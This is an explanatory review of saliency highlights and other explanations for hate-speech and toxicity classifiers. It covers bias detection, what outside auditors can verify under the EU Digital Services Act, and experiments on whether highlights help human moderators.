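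With three groups, differences can cancel out. If the other versions had probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65, their average would be 0.80 and the measured unfairness would be zero, although the model treats all three groups differently. The tests for race and gender compared only two groups each, so they don't have this problem.

For each highlight, the researchers took the largest attribution of any identity term, ignoring its sign, and calculated how strongly it correlated with the unfairness of the prediction. The table shows some of the results for race, along with comprehensiveness, the faithfulness measure based on removing the highlighted words, in percentage points.

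| Method | BERT: comprehensiveness | BERT: correlation with unfairness | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: correlation with unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 13.2 | 0.62 | 20.1 | 0.27 |
| Occlusion, sign removed | 0.8 | 0.66 | 22.5 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 4.5 | 0.62 | 10.3 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 4.8 | 0.50 | 12.3 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.8 | 0.06 | 11.4 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 10.7 | 0.45 | 14.2 | 0.04 |
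| Kernel SHAP | 6.0 | 0.21 | 11.5 | 0.02 |

Occlusion and gradients summarised by their L2 norm were the most reliable across models. The researchers conclude that such highlights are effective for finding biased predictions. That seems justified for BERT, but the correlation for the language model Qwen3-4B was 0.32, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness.

Kernel SHAP did poorly, which is a problem for audits that rely on SHAP. However, on BERT it took less than half as long as occlusion, so it probably used few altered copies of each comment. A more thorough version might do better, but an outside auditor would still do well to try occlusion first.

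The methods with the best comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, were not always the best at finding bias. Removing the sign from occlusion sharply reduced its comprehensiveness on BERT but slightly raised its correlation with unfairness. Comprehensiveness depends on how a method ranks all the words, and without signs, a word that counts strongly against the label can rank first. The bias measure uses only the identity terms and measures how much they matter in either direction.

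The two measures also use different baselines, which mattered in the earlier example of "Muslims run this shop". Comprehensiveness removes words, while the unfairness measure replaces one group with another. A faithful highlight can therefore mark "Muslims" strongly even when the prediction is fair by the unfairness measure.

**Choosing the fairest model.** The researchers tested whether a developer could choose the fairest of several models by picking the one whose highlights mark identity terms least strongly on average. They compared seven versions of each BERT-type model and four of each language model, most of them debiased in some way. No explanation method consistently ranked the models as well as measuring unfairness directly on a separate set of comments, which ranked the language models perfectly.

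The researchers think debiasing changes a model's attributions as well as its behaviour, so attributions from different models aren't on the same scale. If one model gives "Muslims" an attribution of 0.3 and another gives it 0.2, the second may still be more biased.

Which model is fairest also depends on the measure. Training BERT on extra copies of comments with the groups swapped, a debiasing method, reduced average unfairness for race from 3.2 to 0.5 percentage points. But the gap in how often the model missed toxic comments about Black and white people rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points. A highlight on an identity term would not reveal this trade-off.

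**Retesting debiased models.** Like Kennedy and colleagues, the researchers trained models to give identity terms smaller attributions. With integrated gradients, this cut the disparity in missed toxic comments about Black and white people from 8.9 to 2.1 points and lowered accuracy by one point, but it raised the disparity in false positives from 1.0 to 3.3 points.

Such training might leave a model biased but stop the highlights from showing it, so the researchers repeated the bias test on the versions of BERT they had debiased for race. Occlusion and most of the L2 methods still identified the remaining biased predictions. Attention became much worse at this, especially when the training had targeted attention itself. An auditor should therefore ask which highlighting method a developer used in training, and check the result with a different one.

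As an alternative to highlights, Qwen3-4B was also prompted to judge whether bias had influenced each of its own 4,000 predictions on comments about race, and it flagged only 86. Average unfairness was 0.07 percentage points for those 86 and 2.59 for the rest, so the model had mostly flagged fair predictions.

The much larger GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399 predictions, which had an average unfairness of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the rest. Simply flagging the half of the predictions with the largest gradients on identity terms gave an average of 5.02 points, compared with 0.09 for the other half. The gradient method had the advantage of a list of identity terms, but a developer looking for racial bias would normally have one too.

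In a small study, people used highlights to rate how biased 48 predictions seemed. Their ratings correlated most strongly with measured unfairness when the highlights came from occlusion with the sign removed (0.43) or from attention (0.40). The correlation was only 0.12 for the highlights they found easiest to understand, which came from gradient times input summarised by its L2 norm.

All these results depend on treating word swaps as the correct answer. But if a sensible swap exists, an auditor can measure the unfairness directly and doesn't need a highlight to predict it. Swapping one group for another also takes only one extra run of the model, while occlusion takes one for every token. The study is more useful where no swap makes sense, because it gives some idea of which highlights to trust there.

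### Reading individual mistakes

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) looked for errors of any kind instead of one known bias. They trained RoBERTa on 20,000 Civil Comments and tested it on another 4,000. The model wrongly flagged 118 comments and missed 120.

The classifier wrongly flagged 3% of the 3,684 harmless comments in the test set and missed 38% of the 316 toxic ones. Dhara and Sheth take the similar counts of these two errors as a sign that the classifier leans neither way, but the error rates are very different because the test set had far fewer toxic comments. The classifier's 94% accuracy is also only slightly better than the 92% it would score by never flagging anything.

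The researchers then compared SHAP with integrated gradients on examples of correct and incorrect decisions. SHAP tended to mark a few strong words, such as insults and political terms, while integrated gradients spread the attributions over more of the comment. One false positive was a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses". They conclude that the classifier reacts too strongly to single words in false positives and overlooks indirect hostility in the comments it misses.

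That account is plausible, but they relied on selected cases and did not count how many of the 238 errors fit it. SHAP also highlighted only a few words in a comment that the classifier had correctly flagged, so a concentrated highlight doesn't distinguish mistakes from correct decisions. Coding all 238 errors and a similar number of correct decisions would have been manageable and would have provided much stronger evidence.

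### When the auditor doesn't know what to look for

An auditor who suspects bias against Muslims knows which words to check, but a fault she has not thought of is much harder to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image classifiers for X-rays and dog breeds. They planted one of three shortcuts in the training images: a small text tag, stripes or a blurred background.

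To confirm that a classifier relied on a shortcut, such as a tag in the image, researchers added the tag to images that the classifier had put in other classes and counted how many it then moved to the class associated with the tag. Classifiers that relied on the shortcut moved more than 85% of the images, and normal ones moved less than 10%.

The highlights could reveal the visible shortcuts when the researchers knew what to look for and used images that contained them. They were less effective at revealing the blurred background. On images without the shortcut, they did not reliably distinguish a faulty classifier from a normal one. They could also raise false alarms by marking the tag when the classifier didn't rely on it.

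In another study, 200 people judged whether a dog breed classifier was ready to use. Some saw SmoothGrad highlights, some other kinds of explanation, and some only the predictions. Half of the participants were not told about possible shortcuts, and none of the explanations helped them detect any. SmoothGrad didn't help those who were told either. Only a method that measures a classifier's sensitivity to a concept chosen in advance helped them, and only when the shortcut was visible.

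Suppose a nudity classifier has learned to recognise the watermark of a pornography site. On photos without the watermark, the highlights would probably mark skin and look sensible. It would be hard for an auditor to suspect the watermark, because she would have to come across photos that contain it and notice that the highlights marked it. Once she suspected it, she could easily check for a false alarm by pasting the watermark onto harmless photos and seeing whether their scores rise.

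*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to test whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may do so after all. Highlights have revealed unexpected features before, such as the message headers that Ribeiro and colleagues found with LIME and the donuts in the audit of nudity classifiers. Those features were visible in ordinary inputs and common enough for someone to notice. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images, and a shortcut word may be easier to find because software can average its attribution over thousands of posts. "Nitrous" was found this way, though nobody would have thought to put it on a list of identity terms.

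### Choosing between highlights and direct tests

Three made-up classifiers show what each kind of test can miss. The threshold is 0.65, and all three sentences are harmless.

| Classifier | "My neighbours are Muslim" | "My neighbours are Christian" | "We're cooking for Eid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A word swap detects the problem in classifier A, with a difference of 0.6, but misses the one in B, which wrongly flags both groups. A test like HateCheck, which counts how many harmless sentences a classifier flags, would detect the problems in A and B. Both tests would miss the problem in C unless someone had thought to include "Eid". Highlights on C's false positives might well show "Eid" repeatedly.

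Word swaps are the best choice for measuring how differently a classifier treats two known groups, or for comparing several models or services. They work less well when the new sentence means something different or sounds odd. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in a sentence about gay marriage, for example, produces a phrase that hardly anyone uses, so the score may change for that reason alone. Word swaps are also hard to use for dialect, which often involves the whole sentence.

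HateCheck is better for known types of mistake, such as flagging neutral statements about a group or abuse aimed at objects, because each test sentence has a clear correct answer. But the sentences are short and come from templates. A classifier could pass them all and still fail on a long, sarcastic comment or on a topic the test leaves out.

Highlights are most useful for suggesting what caused a classifier's mistakes, after a direct test or a sample of real decisions has found them. They are a poor way to measure the size of a bias or to certify that a model has none. If "Eid" keeps appearing in the highlights on false positives, the auditor can write 50 harmless sentences about Eid and 50 about Easter, and compare how many of each the classifier flags. That takes 100 queries, fewer than SHAP needs to try four random orders of the words in a single 30-word post.

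## What an outside auditor can verify

An auditor testing a platform's classifier depends on the platform to answer her queries, and the platform may not want her to find a bias. How much she can verify depends on what the platform lets her see and on who computes the highlights.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the auditor can compute | Cost for a 30-word post |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | Which single words reverse the decision when deleted | 31 test posts |
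| Scores | Occlusion | 31 queries |
| Scores | Shapley values from 100 random word orders | About 3,000 queries |
| Scores | LIME | 1,000 to 5,000 queries |
| Weights and gradients | Plain gradients | One forward and one backward pass |
| Weights and gradients | Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Decision logs | No highlights, but a record of scores, thresholds and actions | No queries |
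| Training data | No highlights, but counts of how often each word came with a violation label | No queries |

An auditor who sees only a classifier's decisions misses any change in score that doesn't cross the decision threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.65 and deleting a word lowers a post's score from 0.95 to 0.70, the decision stays the same, so the word seems to have no effect.

For an audit of 2,000 flagged posts of 30 words each, occlusion takes 62,000 queries and the Shapley values take six million. At ten queries a second, occlusion would take under two hours and the Shapley values about a week.

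Decision logs can show which threshold and model version applied to a past post and whether a person overruled the classifier, none of which can be learned from the model's weights. They may also be the only way to find wrongly removed posts. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Doing Audits Right?* that samples collected after moderation leave out content the platform has already filtered. A researcher who collects public posts can therefore find violations that the classifier missed, but not the harmless posts it removed.

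*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because this lets the auditor observe the behaviour of the system itself. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a rigorous audit needs more. Scores alone are very useful for finding a known bias, since occlusion and word swaps need nothing else. But an auditor can't tell from scores alone whether the model she is querying is the one that moderates the platform.

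### Why one explanation can't be checked

Sometimes the platform computes the explanation itself and sends it with the decision. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives each of them another reason. If he tells a woman that it's because of her white shoes, she can check that her shoes are white and that he has refused her, but not that he refuses everyone in white shoes.

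Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a user who receives one explanation from a platform cannot use it to rule out a hidden reason for the decision. This is because, for any single yes-or-no decision, half of all possible innocent rules would have given the same answer.

Comparing several explanations can expose a contradiction. If a woman is told she was refused entry because of her white shoes, then sees a man in white shoes walk in, the shoes were not the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan look for pairs of inputs that match on every feature the platform says it uses but get different decisions. One such pair proves that a hidden feature mattered, and every classifier that relies on a hidden feature has at least one such pair.

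To see how rare these pairs are, they trained 30 small neural networks to classify bank customers as good or bad credit risks. They then gave 50 customers one another's values for employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign nationality. Changing all four values reversed 4.25% of the decisions, and changing only sex and marital status reversed 0.27%.

At those rates, an auditor would need about 106 pairs to have a 99% chance of finding a contradiction if she changes all four features, and about 1,700 if she changes only sex and marital status. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, but those figures are for a 99.9% chance.) Le Merrer and Trédan reasonably conclude that a lone user could hardly detect the deception, but their argument is much weaker for an auditor with black-box access. Testing 1,700 pairs takes at most 3,400 queries, and Hartmann and colleagues sent over a million for their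 SHAP analysis alone.

She still has to meet some conditions:

- **The pairs must match.** The same words posted from two accounts might get different results because one account has strikes, or because the platform updated its model in between. Le Merrer and Trédan acknowledge that outsiders may not know all the features a platform uses.
- **The platform must let her continue.** It could limit her queries or block her account.
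- **The explanation must make a claim that can fail.** A highlight on "vermin" doesn't mean that every post containing "vermin" violates the rules, so a harmless post about rats doesn't contradict it. An auditor could ask the platform to commit to something firmer, such as "replacing the group's name would not change this decision".

Finding no contradiction in 1,700 pairs doesn't prove that the classifier is fair either, since a rarer bias could easily have escaped.

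Occasionally a single explanation is enough to show that a platform gives false ones, because the recipient knows it is false. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to accounts that had never commented on anything.

### The freedom to choose a convenient explanation

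In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that a platform can mislead an auditor without lying, by choosing among several defensible explanations. They focus on cases where the two sides' interests conflict, as when someone wants to contest a bank's refusal to give her a loan.

They identify four choices that shape an explanation: the method, its settings, the exact classifier, and the reference data with which the method compares the input. In their experiments, each of these could change the result:

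- SHAP gave a large attribution to the first of 12 features for one person's predicted income, while another method, DiCE, ranked the ninth highest.
- Two kinds of classifier agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes, but SHAP explained a prediction they shared differently.
- In a toy example, changing the reference data moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other.

The same problem arose with the post "Muslims run this shop". The attribution of "Muslims" was 0.40 when the word was compared with a blank, and 0.05 when it was compared with "Christians". A platform accused of penalising any mention of religion could publish the 0.05 figure without saying anything false.

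Suppose a platform can choose from four saliency methods, three baselines and two ways of combining the scores for pieces of a word. It can then produce 24 highlights for each post and needs to publish only one. If each highlight has an independent 10% chance of leaving the identity term unmarked, the platform has a 92% chance of finding at least one that leaves it unmarked. The true chance would be lower because real highlights overlap.

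Bordt and colleagues also cite work showing that models can be made to produce innocent-looking highlights while their decisions stay biased. Their main argument doesn't depend on this, because ordinary choices already give the platform enough freedom.

One argument against relying on a platform's explanations is that an examiner can check them only if she can query the classifier. With that access, the argument goes, she no longer needs the explanations and should test the classifier directly.

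This is good advice about explanations the platform supplies. As Bordt and colleagues say, it doesn't apply to a developer debugging her own model, since she gains nothing by choosing a flattering highlight. They also expect much of their criticism not to apply to models simple enough to read directly, though they know of no research on such models in a dispute.

An auditor can ask "how far does the score fall if I delete this word?", which has one correct answer for a given model. The claim that no explanation is uniquely correct applies to vaguer questions, such as "why did this post score 0.9?" If the auditor asks the narrower question and measures the answer herself, the platform has much less room to choose an explanation that suits it. Highlights that she computes can still help her find words she hadn't thought to test.

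### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is for the auditor to run the method with her own software. The platform supplies scores or weights, and she chooses the posts, the method and the baseline. This removes most of the platform's freedom to influence the explanation, which is what worries Bordt and colleagues. The platform still chooses which classifier to build, but that is what she is auditing.

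An outside auditor should choose her settings before she sees any results. In a short written plan, she might commit to taking 500 removed posts at random, replacing each word in turn with a mask token, and counting the posts in which masking an identity term lowers the score most. If that happens in more than 10% of the posts, she would follow up with word swaps. She could leave a copy of the plan with the regulator.

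A plan like this also restrains the auditor, since one hoping for a scandal could otherwise pick the most damaging of the 24 highlights. The plan would fit into existing EU audits. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, the rules already require auditors to describe their intended tests and justify their sample sizes.

Using several methods helps if the auditor chooses them in advance and publishes all the results. At least one should be a method the developer didn't use in training, as the retest of debiased models showed. If two methods disagree about a word, the auditor can delete or swap it and report the change in the classifier's score.

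An auditor's checks don't help if the platform gives her a different model from the one it uses. To detect this, she can pick past decisions at random from the logs, run the same posts through her copy, and compare the scores. If the copy disagrees with the real system on 2% of decisions, a sample of about 230 gives her a 99% chance of finding at least one mismatch.

Some mismatches have innocent causes. The platform may have updated the model, or the score may depend on account details missing from the log. A language model that writes out its reasoning can also give different scores to the same post, so the auditor would have to compare average scores over several runs.

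The platform also supplies the logs, so the auditor needs some evidence from another source. Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users and observing how the platform's algorithms respond to them. For a moderation classifier, she could publish harmless test posts from ordinary-looking accounts and check whether the platform removes the ones that her copy of the model flags. She could also record a digital fingerprint of the model file at the start of the audit and ask for it again at the end, which would show whether the file had changed.

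Le Merrer and Trédan hope for a cryptographic proof that an explanation came from the model that made the decision. Similar proofs let customers check that a remote server still holds their data, but in 2019 the researchers knew of none for explanations.

### What EU law lets auditors see

The *Digital Services Act* (DSA; European Parliament and Council, 2022) gives different people different kinds of access to very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

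| Article | Who gets access | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | An independent auditor, at least once a year | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions |
| 40 | National regulators and the European Commission | Data for monitoring compliance, and explanations of how algorithms work |
| 40 | Researchers approved by a national regulator | Data for studying risks to society |
| 69 | Commission inspectors | Premises and records, and access to and explanations of algorithms |
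| 72 | The Commission, with outside experts if it wants them | Access to databases and algorithms, and explanations of them |

Article 37 formally gives the auditor very broad access, which could include weights, logs and training data, but the platform chooses and pays her. Approved researchers are more independent, but Article 40 gives them access to data without clearly entitling them to run altered posts through a classifier. Even the data can be hard to get. *EC finds Meta and TikTok breached transparency rules under DSA* reports the Commission's initial finding that researchers were left with partial or unreliable data.

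The Commission is in the strongest position because it can order access and appoint its own experts. A platform asked for "explanations" might send highlights it had computed itself. If Bordt and colleagues are right, the Commission should instead ask for access to the classifier and let its experts run the tests.

A separate regulation sets out how auditors should work. Its definition of a test, which Sekwenz and colleagues quote, covers "measurements, experiments or other checks, including checks of algorithmic systems". Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, explains that auditors are required to run such tests only when they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance, but may run them at any time. He argues that outside evidence can be enough to raise such doubts. If he is right, a published study showing that a platform's classifier flags harmless posts about Muslims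 might oblige the auditor to test that classifier.

### What the published audits did

Nineteen companies published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. Large accounting firms wrote most of them, and Holznagel found little sign of ambitious testing in the reports. In its report on YouTube, the accounting firm EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements.

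Auditors also skipped many of the duties that the Commission was already investigating. For Facebook, these included the duty to give users reasons for a restriction. Under its agreement with Meta, EY would offer no legal interpretation, so it largely measured Facebook against the wording of the law and Meta's own definitions.

Solarova and colleagues examined the audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found no advanced methods for assessing algorithms in them. They studied the rules on recommendations, children and advertising rather than moderation, but the findings are still worrying. YouTube's auditors said they had validated its system for telling children from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but they gave no accuracy figure and didn't describe their method. TikTok's auditors admitted that they lacked evidence about its recommendation controls, and TikTok received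 a worse result. A platform's result may therefore depend partly on how candid its auditor is.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical. It assessed how X handles risks to society, although the Commission was investigating the same subject, and reported shortcomings. X then hired a different firm, BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no opinion on ten provisions under investigation, including those on risk.

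The DSA requires platforms to enforce their rules in a diligent, objective and proportionate way, so an auditor could reasonably test for bias. BDO's report defines meeting this requirement as acting "in accordance with X's policies". The firm concluded that X had complied after making an inquiry and reading X's published rules and terms, without testing a classifier.

Platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, along with its possible error rate. None of the 11 procedures BDO lists for checking X's transparency report mentions accuracy or error rates, but BDO again concluded that X had complied.

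Nothing here indicates that an auditor has run a saliency method on a moderation classifier. BDO's procedures for X's terms, transparency reports and notices to users consist almost entirely of making inquiries and inspecting documents, web pages and systems. Parts of Article 40 give regulators stronger powers to demand data and explanations of algorithms, but X reported that it received no requests under them between August 2024 and June 2025.

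KPMG (2026), which audits platforms itself, reports that audit outcomes are steadily improving, although platforms still struggle with content moderation and transparency reporting. The better outcomes may reflect better paperwork or more lenient auditors, so they are weak evidence that the classifiers have improved.

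## Whether highlights help human moderators

A moderator may have less than 20 seconds for each post, while an auditor can spend weeks on a sample. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes the main purpose of explanations as helping moderators decide faster, more accurately and more consistently. Experiments give some evidence that explanations make decisions faster, but none of the main ones shows that highlighting words makes people more accurate than leaving the post unmarked.

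### An experiment with an unreliable classifier

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested highlights with 588 online workers and 96 Wikipedia comments. First, 108 of the workers said whether they found the comments toxic, with 54 people rating each comment. The other 480 each read 48 comments and guessed whether under 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75%, or over 75% of the raters had called each one toxic. This gave every comment a correct answer, although toxicity is partly a matter of opinion. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

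The researchers chose many comments that their classifier got wrong, so it picked the right band for only 37.5% of the sample, compared with 86% of ordinary comments. They argued that an explanation is useful only if it helps people overrule the classifier's mistakes more often than they reject its correct answers. With an accurate classifier, an explanation could raise people's accuracy just by persuading them to agree.

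One part of the classifier selects words, and another part classifies the comment using only those words. Highlights of the selected words are more faithful than most because the second part never receives the rest of the comment. The researchers also tried "partial" highlights, which kept only one selected phrase, and "keyword" highlights, which came from a separate word-counting model. There were six groups of 80 workers each.

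| What the workers saw | Right band | Too low | Too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.544 | 0.276 | 0.179 | 10.16 |
| Highlights | 0.514 | 0.353 | 0.133 | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 0.525 | 0.315 | 0.160 | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 0.524 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 9.95 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | 0.526 | 0.357 | 0.116 | 10.65 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 0.518 | 0.346 | 0.135 | 9.88 |

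(The paper calls the "too low" and "too high" figures false negative and false positive rates. But the three shares add up to 1 in every row, apart from rounding, so they must be shares of all answers.)

Adding highlights to the prediction barely changed accuracy, which was 0.524 with them and 0.525 without. The researchers planned for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change, so they could have missed a small benefit, but there is no sign of one in the table.

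The workers did rely on the prediction. Their answers matched the classifier's 43% of the time when they saw only the comment and 54% when they also saw its prediction, and adding highlights made no real difference to this. Seeing the prediction made them more accurate where the classifier was right and less accurate where it was wrong.

Highlights changed the kind of mistake made by workers who saw no prediction. In every 1,000 answers, about 77 more were too low and 46 fewer were too high. These workers agreed with the classifier no more often than those who saw only the comment, so they weren't simply inferring its prediction from the red words. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted text and overlooked toxicity elsewhere.

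Comments without highlights may be a particular risk. The classifier tended to highlight nothing in comments it classified as harmless, and workers were less inclined to question a lack of highlighting than a red highlight. Highlights could therefore leave a platform worse off if its main concern is missing threats, while a platform more concerned about deleting harmless posts might accept that trade-off.

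When workers saw the prediction, highlights cut the time per comment from 11.87 to 9.95 seconds. But workers with no help took 10.16 seconds, so most of that saving only reversed a delay that the prediction had caused. The saving and the delay were both only just statistically significant. When the researchers left out the 22 least accurate workers, the delay was no longer significant, but the saving remained.

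Keyword highlights, which came from a different model, did about as well as full highlights on both accuracy and time. The time saved is therefore not evidence that people understood the classifier. Carton and colleagues also say that a platform could probably save as much time with a list of offensive words.

### Professional moderators at Snapchat

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, recruited 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts in three blocks of 800. One block showed only the post, and another added the text of the rule it had supposedly broken. The third marked parts of the post and labelled their role in the violation. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the labels would identify "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

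The labelled spans saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average 18.14 seconds. Over 800 posts, that is about 18 minutes out of four hours. The text of the rule had no effect on speed, probably because experienced moderators already know the rules. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they had read it only when in doubt and 12% said they had ignored it, while 60% said they had used the labelled spans consistently.

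Individual results varied a good deal around the average. Nine moderators became significantly faster with the spans, 13 showed no clear change and three became slower. All three slower moderators had seen the spans in their first block, when they were still getting used to unfamiliar posts. The researchers varied the order of the blocks between moderators, which should largely remove the effect of block order from the average.

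Accuracy did not change significantly. This offers limited reassurance because 90% of the posts broke the policy, so a moderator who always answered "violation" would have matched 90% of the labels. The researchers also checked harmless posts and posts with wrong explanations separately, which is more informative, and found no significant change in either group.

People wrote these explanations because the best model available for the task had an F1 score of only about 53%. To imitate a good but imperfect system, Calabrese and colleagues attached wrong explanations to 10% of the posts and included another 10% that were harmless, as if the system had flagged them by mistake. No model available in 2024 was that accurate, and some moderators still complained about the errors. The 7.4% saving is therefore closer to what very good highlights could achieve than to what a saliency method would achieve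 today.

### Choosing which decisions to leave to the classifier

Moderators can also use highlights to decide when a classifier may act without them. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 online workers to write rules for when it may do so. A rule might be "if a comment contains 'idiot' and the classifier labels it toxic, report it".

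The workers searched for a keyword and read the comments that contained it. One group saw only the comments, and their rules reported every comment with the keyword. A second group also saw the classifier's predictions, and a third saw the predictions with highlights. A fourth group saw the predictions, the highlights and a list of the 15 words the classifier selected most often. Half the workers used Wikipedia comments like those in the classifier's training data. The rest used Reddit comments, on which the classifier was much less accurate.

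The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. People's rules had higher precision than the classifier on both sites, but showing highlights did not improve precision significantly over showing predictions alone. On Reddit, the list of 15 words lowered the precision of each worker's combined rules.

Lai and colleagues suspect that the list led people to choose a common swear word that Reddit users often write in harmless comments. However, 58.6% of workers chose that word both with the list and with predictions alone. The list may have done more harm by drawing people away from better words. One slur that was a very reliable sign of toxicity on Reddit appeared in 66% of workers' rules with the list and 86% with predictions alone.

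People wrote significantly more rules per minute with the list than with predictions alone, but on Reddit the rules had lower precision. Lai and colleagues think people used the listed words as hints and needed more encouragement to check them.

### Discomfort

Highlights might make the unpleasant work of reading hate speech a little easier. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, showed 283 online workers 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate. Only six were hateful according to the dataset's labels. One group saw the tweets alone, another saw LIME highlights, and a third saw counterfactual explanations, which are slightly edited versions of the tweets that the classifier would not flag. The researchers wrote these edits themselves because language models produced poor ones.

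The workers rated six negative feelings before and after the task, for a total score between 6 and 30. The score rose by 3.4 points for those without explanations and by 1.7 for those with highlights. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights let people look at a few hateful words without taking in the whole sentence. If so, the workers' negative feelings rose less because they read less of the text, which is also the cause Carton and colleagues proposed for missed toxicity.

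Counterfactual explanations raised negative feelings by 4.1 points among Asian participants and 1.7 among non-Asian participants, but the Asian participants finished faster, in 257 seconds compared with 349. The researchers warn that a platform could save money by giving anti-Asian posts to Asian moderators, who would bear more of the distress. Among participants shown highlights, discomfort did not differ significantly between the two groups.

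Participants also rated how far they agreed with negative statements about China and South Korea. Agreement rose more among people who saw counterfactual explanations than among those who saw only the tweets. Among people who saw highlights, it rose somewhat more for non-Asian participants than for Asian ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

These results are suggestive at best. The researchers compared five outcomes across three conditions and two groups without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so a few of the significant differences may be due to chance. The accuracy result is especially doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues report that people were significantly more accurate with highlights than with counterfactual explanations, but the published averages are 47.6% and 46.5%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Such a small difference between the two conditions would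 not be significant with this many people, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hiding or softening hateful text protects moderators, in a study of 80 Korean speakers, 11 of whom had been moderators. Some participants saw comments with the target hidden, some saw milder wording, and some saw both changes but could click to reveal the original. Participants rated the modified comments as less severe, but they felt no better and no less tired than the control group. Accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.80 in every group.

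The control group saw the original comments with the target highlighted and the offensive words underlined, which Park and colleagues call standard visual support. No group saw unmarked comments, so the experiment can't show whether the marking helped. The researchers also marked words in harmless comments so that participants couldn't identify hate speech just by looking for marks.

### Written explanations and wrong advice

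A written explanation can state a stereotype that the post only implies. *BiasX* (2023) tested such explanations with 454 online workers and 30 posts, of which ten were easy to judge, ten were subtly toxic and ten looked toxic but were harmless. The explanations named the targeted group and the implied stereotype, or gave a reason the post was harmless, such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

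Explanations written by the researchers raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points overall, 7.2 on the subtly toxic posts and 7.7 on the deceptively harmless ones. This is the clearest gain in accuracy in any of these experiments, but the explanations were always correct and largely revealed the answer. Even with this help, workers identified only 64.1% of the subtly toxic posts.

GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, wrote explanations for another group. The explanations were correct for 60% of the subtly toxic posts, and the paper reports a gain of 2.4 points on these posts. That gain is uncertain because it doesn't fit the paper's accuracy figures. Accuracy was 56.4% with the model's explanations and 64.1% with the researchers', a gap of 7.7 points, but the reported gains differ by only 4.8 points. The mismatch might arise because the accuracy figures are based on two categories, combined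 from four possible moderation decisions.

Wrong explanations made workers less accurate. For one subtly toxic post, 39.8% of workers judged it correctly after seeing a model-generated explanation that it was harmless, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation.

Both kinds of explanation also added four to five seconds per post. Naming only the targeted group added about as much time without improving accuracy, although workers had just one or two extra words to read. Of the workers shown only the group, 56% found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those shown full explanations. Moderators may have extra work when a label names the group a post might attack but doesn't explain how.

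Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, studied wrong advice more directly. They asked 450 ordinary users in Germany to report illegal posts and choose the law each post broke. One group saw a single law suggested by an AI, with a short reason. Another saw AI arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. Each participant with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

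| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice when the advice was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right choice when the advice was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the advice was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 4.7-point difference when the advice was right could be due to chance. If the figures are taken at face value, arguments for and against give better results overall unless the advice is right more than about 86% of the time. Wrong suggestions did the most harm when they named closely related laws, which sounded plausible, while people more often rejected irrelevant ones.

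A highlight on a flagged post usually shows only the evidence for the flag, so it resembles a single suggestion. Using a second colour for words that count against the flag might help moderators question it. Carton and colleagues list the lack of such marking as a limitation of their experiment.

### Why the results differ

| Study | People | Help | Advice correct | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
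| Carton and colleagues | Online workers | Highlights added to a prediction | 38% | No change | 1.9 seconds less |
| Calabrese and colleagues | Professionals | Labelled spans | 80% | No significant change | 1.3 seconds less |
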